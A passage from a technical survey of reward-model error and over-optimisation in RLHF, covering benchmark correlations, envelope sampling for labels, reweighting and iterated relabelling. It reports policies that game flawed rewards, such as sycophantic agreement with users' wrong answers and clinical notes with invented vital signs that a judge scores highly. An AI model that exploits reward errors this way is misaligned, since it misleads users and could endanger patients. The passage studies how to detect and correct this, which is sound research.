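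Another possible score is calibration. If R̂ is well calibrated, answers that it gives an 80% chance of winning a comparison win about 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate, though ranking the models by calibration and by accuracy gave different orders. They left the effect on trained policies to future work. Wen and colleagues had already tested calibration error and found that its rank correlation with policy performance was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

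### Few reward models, artificial judges and one recipe

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the danger of relying on a handful of reward models. It tests whether a reward model can recognise which of two generally good answers meets a particular user's criteria. To check whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the policy, the paper used six reward models with a policy of half a billion parameters, and another language model judged the policy's answers against the criteria. The rank correlation between the benchmark scores and the policy's judged quality was 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

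Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is a faithful predictor, but six reward models are too few to support this. Two random orderings of six items have a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on one reward model, internlm2-1.8b, which had the lowest accuracy (54% on average) yet produced the second-best policy with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper gives a confidence interval of about 3 percentage points either way for each model's accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for other models.

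The reward model internlm2-20b ranked 66% of the pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it with PPO scored 0.077, worse than the untrained policy's 0.136. The policy trained on internlm2-1.8b, a smaller model from the same family, scored 0.329. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the policies near answers on which the reward models were reliable.

The intervals in this table come from Fisher's approximation, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation. They are rough because there are so few reward models. They are also probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent draws when many share a base model or training data.

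| Study | Score | Optimisation | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *PRMB* | Benchmark score | Best-of-n | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Ma and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Lai and colleagues | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
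| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Policy gradient, one pass | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |

Even with the 13 reward models of Shang and colleagues, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Only the best-of-16 result is precise. Clear failures, such as the collapse with RRM-32B, are therefore better evidence that accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly than the estimated correlations are.

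Most of these experiments also use a model in place of human judges. If the judge shares an error with the reward model, a policy that exploits the error will look good. In the three-answer example, if the judge had also scored C at 1.2, always answering C would have looked like the best possible policy. Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs contain carefully written answers, and optimisation may lead a policy to produce very different ones. This problem affects Malik and colleagues' results less, because a program can check the answers to many of their tasks.

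Most of the studies also use a single setup, with one training method, one penalty and a limited choice of policies. The same reward model can do well in one setup and badly in another. In the three-answer example, changing only the strength of the KL penalty can make the policy trained on R̂ good or nearly worthless. A correlation measured after a short run or under a strong penalty may not hold if a developer optimises harder.

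### Testing ε as a predictor

None of these studies tested ε. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues could have done so without collecting labels, because each group used a reward model as the true reward and could compute its values.

Wen and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing measures of reward model quality on five answers per prompt. One measure was the Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards, which also underlies the EPIC distance and, like ε, depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Its rank correlation with policy performance was 0.663 for best-of-n and 0.685 for PPO. Ranking accuracy on the same answers reached 0.656 and 0.671, and the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error. Including the size of the rewards thus added almost nothing to the prediction. But these reward models differed only in how many of their training labels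 were wrong, so a model with larger errors probably misordered more pairs too, and most sensible measures would have ranked the models similarly.

In theory, ε should be better than ranking accuracy at detecting slow learning. The reward model that scores A, B and C at 1, 0.99 and 0 has perfect ranking accuracy but an ε of 0.49. If D matches the initial policy, the average gap in learned reward between two of the policy's answers is at least the average gap in true reward minus 2 × range(R) × ε. The reward variance is at least half the square of the average learned gap. For the reward model with an ε of 0.012 in the three-answer example, the average true gap is 0.50, so the average learned gap is at least 0.476 and the variance is at least 0.113. The actual variance is 0.252.

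A low ε on the initial policy's answers therefore means that R̂ separates them nearly as well as R does. Learning can still be slow if R separates them poorly, as the true reward did in the first passes of Razin and colleagues' experiment. The limit on the variance holds whatever score R̂ gives to C, so the policy can still quickly learn to give the wrong answer.

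## Choosing which outputs to label

So far we have treated D as fixed, but developers choose it when they decide which answers to send to raters. In the three-answer example, this choice matters more than the number of labels. Suppose D matches the reference policy, and optimising R̂ with β = 20 has produced a policy that answers A 48% of the time and C 52%. For a 95% chance of seeing C, a tester needs to label 299 answers from D but only five from the optimised policy. Once the developers have corrected C's score to 0, the same optimisation produces a policy that answers A almost every time.

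Labels from the optimised policy miss common answers that R̂ underrates. If R̂ gave A a score of −1, the optimised policy would practically never answer A, so labelling more of its answers would not show that A is good. Half the labels drawn from D would show it. However, labels from the reference policy miss rare answers that R̂ overrates.

Drawing half the labelled outputs from each policy can fail when R̂ overrates several rare answers by different amounts. Suppose two equally rare, worthless answers have learned rewards of 8 and 5. With β = 2, the optimised policy gives the lower-scoring answer exp(−6) times as often as the other, or about once for every 400 times. The labels show that the answer scoring 8 is worthless, but after that error is corrected, retraining produces a policy that gives the answer scoring 5.

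### The envelope distribution

*How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes a distribution that covers every policy optimisation might plausibly reach. Let ρ be the distribution from which developers draw the answers they label, and let R̂ now stand for the learned reward after they have corrected it with those labels. The paper proves that

penalised regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(R̂ − R).

Penalised regret is the shortfall in the training objective, which includes the penalty for deviating from the reference policy. C is a coverage ratio with ρ in place of D. The variance appears because an error that is the same for every answer does not affect the policy.

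We can derive the limit by gradually changing R̂ into R and considering the optimal policy at each point. The penalised regret equals β times a weighted integral, along this path, of the variance of the error over the current policy's answers. The weights fall from 1 to 0 and integrate to one half. A change of measure then replaces each policy with ρ and introduces the factor C.

The path depends on the unknown R, so the paper takes the worst case over a set of plausible rewards. The distribution with the smallest worst-case C is the envelope:

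1. For each answer, find the highest probability that any policy optimised on a plausible reward would give it.
2. Add up these peak probabilities over all answers, and call the sum Z.
3. Divide each peak probability by Z.

For any ρ, the worst-case C is the largest ratio of an answer's peak probability to its probability under ρ. This is at least the average ratio under ρ, which is Z when ρ covers every answer. The envelope makes all the ratios equal, so it reaches this lower bound.

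The plausible rewards are those close to the original learned reward. Their difference from it may have a standard deviation of at most M over the optimised policy's answers, and a range of at most S. If the optimised policy gives an answer with probability s, the answer's peak probability is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−βσ)), where σ = min(M / √(s(1 − s)), S).

Developers can therefore calculate it from the optimised policy's own probabilities, without knowing R.

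For the three-answer example with β = 20, M = 0.6 and S = 1.2 are about the smallest values that make the true reward plausible. The table compares four ways of drawing labels.

| Labels drawn from | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Worst-case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Optimised policy | 0.476 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.524 | 10⁹ |
| Half from each | 0.485 | 0.248 | 0.267 | 3.9 |
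| Envelope | 0.338 | 0.325 | 0.338 | 3.0 |

The optimised policy scores so badly because some plausible rewards rank B first, and its answers almost never include B.

Drawing labels from the envelope reduces the number needed to guarantee a given limit on regret, though it doesn't lower the limit by itself. Before any correction, the variance of the error is 0.014 under the reference policy and 0.32 under the envelope, where C makes up a third of the answers. But if no error exceeds 1.2 and n fresh labels reveal no errors, the variance is below about 4.3/n with 95% confidence, whichever distribution the labels come from. Guaranteeing a penalised regret below 0.1 then takes about 43,000 labels from the reference policy and 1,300 from the envelope.

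This guarantee requires both the true reward and the corrected reward to lie in the plausible set, which developers usually can't check. S is close to a limit on the largest error, and random sampling can't establish such a limit. Setting S too low isn't always harmful. With S = 0.5, the true reward in the example falls outside the set, but the envelope still puts half its labels on C because the optimised policy already produces C. It puts fewer than one in 90,000 on B, so it would miss an error that made B look worse than it is. Raising S protects against such errors but spreads the labels over more rare answers, most of which may be harmless.

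### Drawing answers from the envelope

In one method, rejection sampling, developers draw an answer from the optimised policy and keep it with probability w × exp(−βS), where w is the answer's peak probability divided by s. The factor w is larger for rarer answers, so the method keeps them more often. It requires no further training, but it can take many draws to keep one answer, about nine billion in the three-answer example.

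The alternative is to add a bonus of ln(w)/β to the learned reward and train the reference policy again. The best policy for this objective is exactly the envelope. *How to post-train on a surrogate* confirmed this on small problems with a known list of answers, but nobody has shown that the method works at scale for a language model.

Rejection sampling remains practical when developers choose S so that they keep most draws. If they keep 80%, the probability of any set of answers differs by at most 0.2 between the envelope and the optimised policy. The answers they label therefore come mostly from the optimised policy, with a moderate preference for its rarer ones.

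### Label counts for many rare errors

The paper also counts labels in a simple model with one good answer and K bad ones. The reference policy gives each bad answer with probability p/K, and the judge scores every bad answer above the good one. Each label corrects the score of only one answer.

Finding all K bad answers takes on the order of K log K labels, even with the best possible sampling distribution. The envelope achieves this when the optimisation pressure is high enough, while the reference policy requires about 1/p times as many labels. With K = 100 and p = 0.01, seeing every bad answer takes about 52,000 labels on average under the reference policy and about 520 under an envelope that spreads its labels almost evenly.

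These counts could be far too high, because real reward models generalise and one label on a bad answer may correct the scores of many similar ones. The count for the envelope could also be too low, because the model used for these counts has no harmless rare answers, which would use up labels. In the paper's simulations with four bad answers, adding good answers raised the number of labels the envelope needed roughly in proportion to the total number of answers.

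The simulations also included bad answers with learned rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With β = 2, the uncorrected reward had a penalised regret of about 4.0. Sixty-four labels from the optimised policy, or from an equal mixture of the two policies, left the regret above 3.4. Sixty-four labels from the envelope brought it below 0.2.

### Sycophancy and invented vital signs

Two experiments tested the method on language models. In both, the learned reward was a judge, meaning a language model that scores answers according to written instructions.

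In the sycophancy experiment, a user asks a trivia question and says they believe a wrong answer. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, can give only the correct answer or the user's. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user, so its error was deliberate. They replaced the judge's score with the true score for every answer they labelled, then calculated the optimal policy exactly at β = 4. The results depend only on which answers they labelled.

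The original policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. The table gives the error rate after optimisation, with 256 labels spread over 58 questions.

| Labels drawn from | 27-billion-parameter judge | 9-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| Reference policy | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Optimised policy | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Labelling answers drawn from the reference policy barely helped because 97% of them were correct, while half of those drawn from the envelope were wrong. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy. Sampling is worthwhile only when developers can't list every possible answer. Here they could, and labelling each one once would take 116 labels and reduce the error rate to 0.06%, which is lower than any sampling method reached with 256 labels.

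The clinical experiment is closer to real use. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs whether or not anyone had measured them. In one transcript, the doctor only remarked that the vital signs looked normal, but the note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

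One method took eight notes from the reference policy, and the other took eight from the envelope. For each method, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge's preferences. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 1.6% before training and 0.5% for both methods after 32 updates. After 128 updates, it was 19.8% with the reference-policy method and 1.0% with the envelope method, so the remaining errors did harm only under stronger optimisation. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training. After 128 updates, it was 0.563 with the reference-policy method and 0.658 with the envelope method.

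The size of this effect is uncertain. Each method had three training runs, and one run produced 26 of the 38 notes counted in the 19.8%. The 95% interval for the difference in fabrication rates is about 5 to 41 percentage points. A single run with older models showed the same pattern, with rates of 17.4% and 0.2%. The reference scores also came from language models, not physicians. This weakens the quality results more than the counts of invented numbers, which anyone can check against the transcript.

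Neither experiment shows much need for the envelope. After 64 updates in the clinical task, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes when the labelled notes came from the reference policy, 4 when they came from the envelope and 1 when they came from the optimised policy. Of the 24 notes that the envelope and the optimised policy each supplied for labelling, 17 were the same. Labelling the outputs that optimisation produces is well supported, but the case for giving extra weight to the rarer ones rests on the theory and the simulations.

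### Reweighting labels that already exist

Developers who can't afford new labels can give more weight to the old ones that resemble what the policy now does. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the fitting loss for each comparison of answers y₁ and y₂ by

[π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] × [π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)],

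where π is the current policy and π_ref is the one that wrote the answers. The weighted average loss on the old comparisons then estimates the loss on comparisons of the current policy's answers.

Weighting helps when the reward model is too simple to fit every answer. Ordinary fitting favors the old answers, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Weighting shifts accuracy toward the answers the policy now gives.

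Weighting can't make up for missing data. In the three-answer example with β = 20, a comparison of A with C gets a weight of about 50, and a comparison of A with B gets a weight near zero. If the data contain only two or three comparisons of A with C and raters happened to prefer C, weighting will make the fitted reward model favour C more strongly. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be extremely large for long answers.

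They therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They train the policy in stages, and before each stage they refit the reward model with the new weights and make the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

In a summarisation task, a larger reward model served as a substitute for the true reward and compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of these comparisons after ordinary PPO training and 73.6% after three stages of the new method, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rates were 57.0% and 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 to 4 points.

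Much of the improvement may come from moving the penalty's reference point. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Because the weights are so flat, these single runs are weak evidence that the reweighting itself matters. The method also requires the probability of every labelled answer under the policy that wrote it, which developers often lack when the data come from many sources.

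### Correcting overrated behaviour

New labels can target the behaviour that R̂ seems to overrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction g to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its runs with those of a second policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. The second policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough to reveal what the optimised policy does wrong.

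A misranked pair doesn't reveal which of the two scores is wrong. If raters prefer A to C, the developers could raise A or lower C. The method fits g with a loss that has three parts:

- The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss makes the corrected reward agree with the comparisons.
- A penalty keeps g near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly.
- A penalty keeps g near zero on the preferred run of each misranked pair, so that most of the correction lowers the other run.

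In the three-answer example, this would lower C's score and leave A's unchanged. Raising the scores of the comparison policy's behaviour instead can also reward its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this when they used the ordinary loss alone, which produced worse and less stable policies. The penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still raise scores that are too low.

They tested the method on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. After two rounds of corrections, it did better than all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, on three of the tasks and tied with one of them on traffic. The final policies also beat the comparison policies on all four tasks. The preferences came from the simulators' true rewards, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with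 people's inconsistent judgements of long runs.

According to a related theorem, once the optimised policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the comparison policy. The theorem assumes preferences without noise, comparisons of every pair of possible runs, and a corrected reward that fits all of those comparisons. Even if these assumptions hold, the comparison policy may be poor, so the optimised policy may be poor too.

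Developers can also search for a reward model's errors before they train a policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to guide the search. To find good answers with low scores, they take a policy trained to give good answers and build each answer one token at a time. At each step they choose among the policy's five most likely tokens, mainly by which gives the lowest learned reward. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and look for the highest reward. They add the answers that R̂ misranks to the data and retrain the reward model from scratch. This method, called REFORM, increased the training data by about 10%.

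Each new answer is labeled good or bad based on which policy wrote it rather than on human judgment, so a mistake by that policy produces a wrong label. The paper uses two large language models to check that the answers generally belong to the intended class, and it suggests human labels as an improvement.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on answers with added padding, repeated phrases, misspellings or capital letters. These changes reduced ranking accuracy less, on average, than they did for ordinary reward models, though not for every kind of change. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs each, these drops are within the margin of error. Training the old reward model further on the new examples alone lowered its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than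 guessing. A language-model judge rated policies optimised on the new reward models about as good as before or slightly less harmful.

The search beat simpler methods most clearly at finding good answers that the reward model scored low. Optimisation mainly exploits the opposite error, bad answers with high scores, and the simpler methods were also good at finding those. When the search considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more of these bad answers, but they were less readable.

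### A working procedure

Because retraining can lead to new errors, developers often repeat the labelling. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to do this using a small language model, with a larger reward model replacing human raters. In each of four rounds, they labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, refitted the learned reward and trained a policy on it.

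Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting each round from the reference policy gave the best results. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Part of the advantage of pooling comes from having more data, but pooling still improved on a single round with the same amount of data. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

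Policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct. When each round continued from the previous policy, average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the learned reward had improved. Restarting the policy each round limits how far it can go in that round, but prevents mistakes from carrying over to the next.

These results suggest the following procedure:

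1. Measure the average error of R̂ on fresh answers from D, with a confidence interval.
2. Optimise a little, starting from the reference policy.
3. Label a random sample of the new policy's answers and measure the average error again.
4. If the two errors are close, increase the optimisation pressure slightly and return to step 3.
5. If the error on the new answers is clearly larger, stop optimising. Add the new labels to the old ones, refit R̂ and start again from step 1.
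6. End the process when refitting no longer brings the two errors together, and keep the policy with the highest measured true reward.

In the three-answer example, the average error on D is 0.012. On the policy's own answers it is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.06 at β = 5, 0.16 at β = 10 and 0.63 at β = 20. At β = 5, when the policy is still near its best, C makes up 5% of its answers. A tester who samples 100 of them has only a 0.5% chance of missing the error on C, compared with 37% for a sample of 100 from D.

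The error can grow while the policy is still improving. Between β = 0 and β = 1, the error nearly doubles, while true reward rises from 0.495 to 0.72. The signed average of R̂ − R shows whether the policy is getting worse, because average true reward equals average learned reward minus this signed average. Between β = 5 and β = 10, learned reward rises by 0.02 and the signed error by 0.09, so true reward falls by 0.07. Because real samples are noisy, detecting a change of this size takes hundreds of labels or more.

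If raters can only compare answers, testers can pair the new policy's answers with the reference policy's and check whether the new ones win as often as R̂ predicts under the Bradley–Terry formula. A win rate well below the prediction suggests that R̂ overestimates the new policy's answers.

Developers need a separate test sample in each round to measure R̂'s error, because R̂ may fit the answers used to refit it closely and others badly. Continuing to label some answers from the reference policy also helps, because the optimised policy soon stops giving answers that R̂ underrates. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of learned and true reward and found that, in every round, the two became less similar again at high KL divergence, even where the average scores showed little of this change. Testers should therefore look separately at the answers with the highest learned rewards,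 because further optimisation will move the policy towards them.
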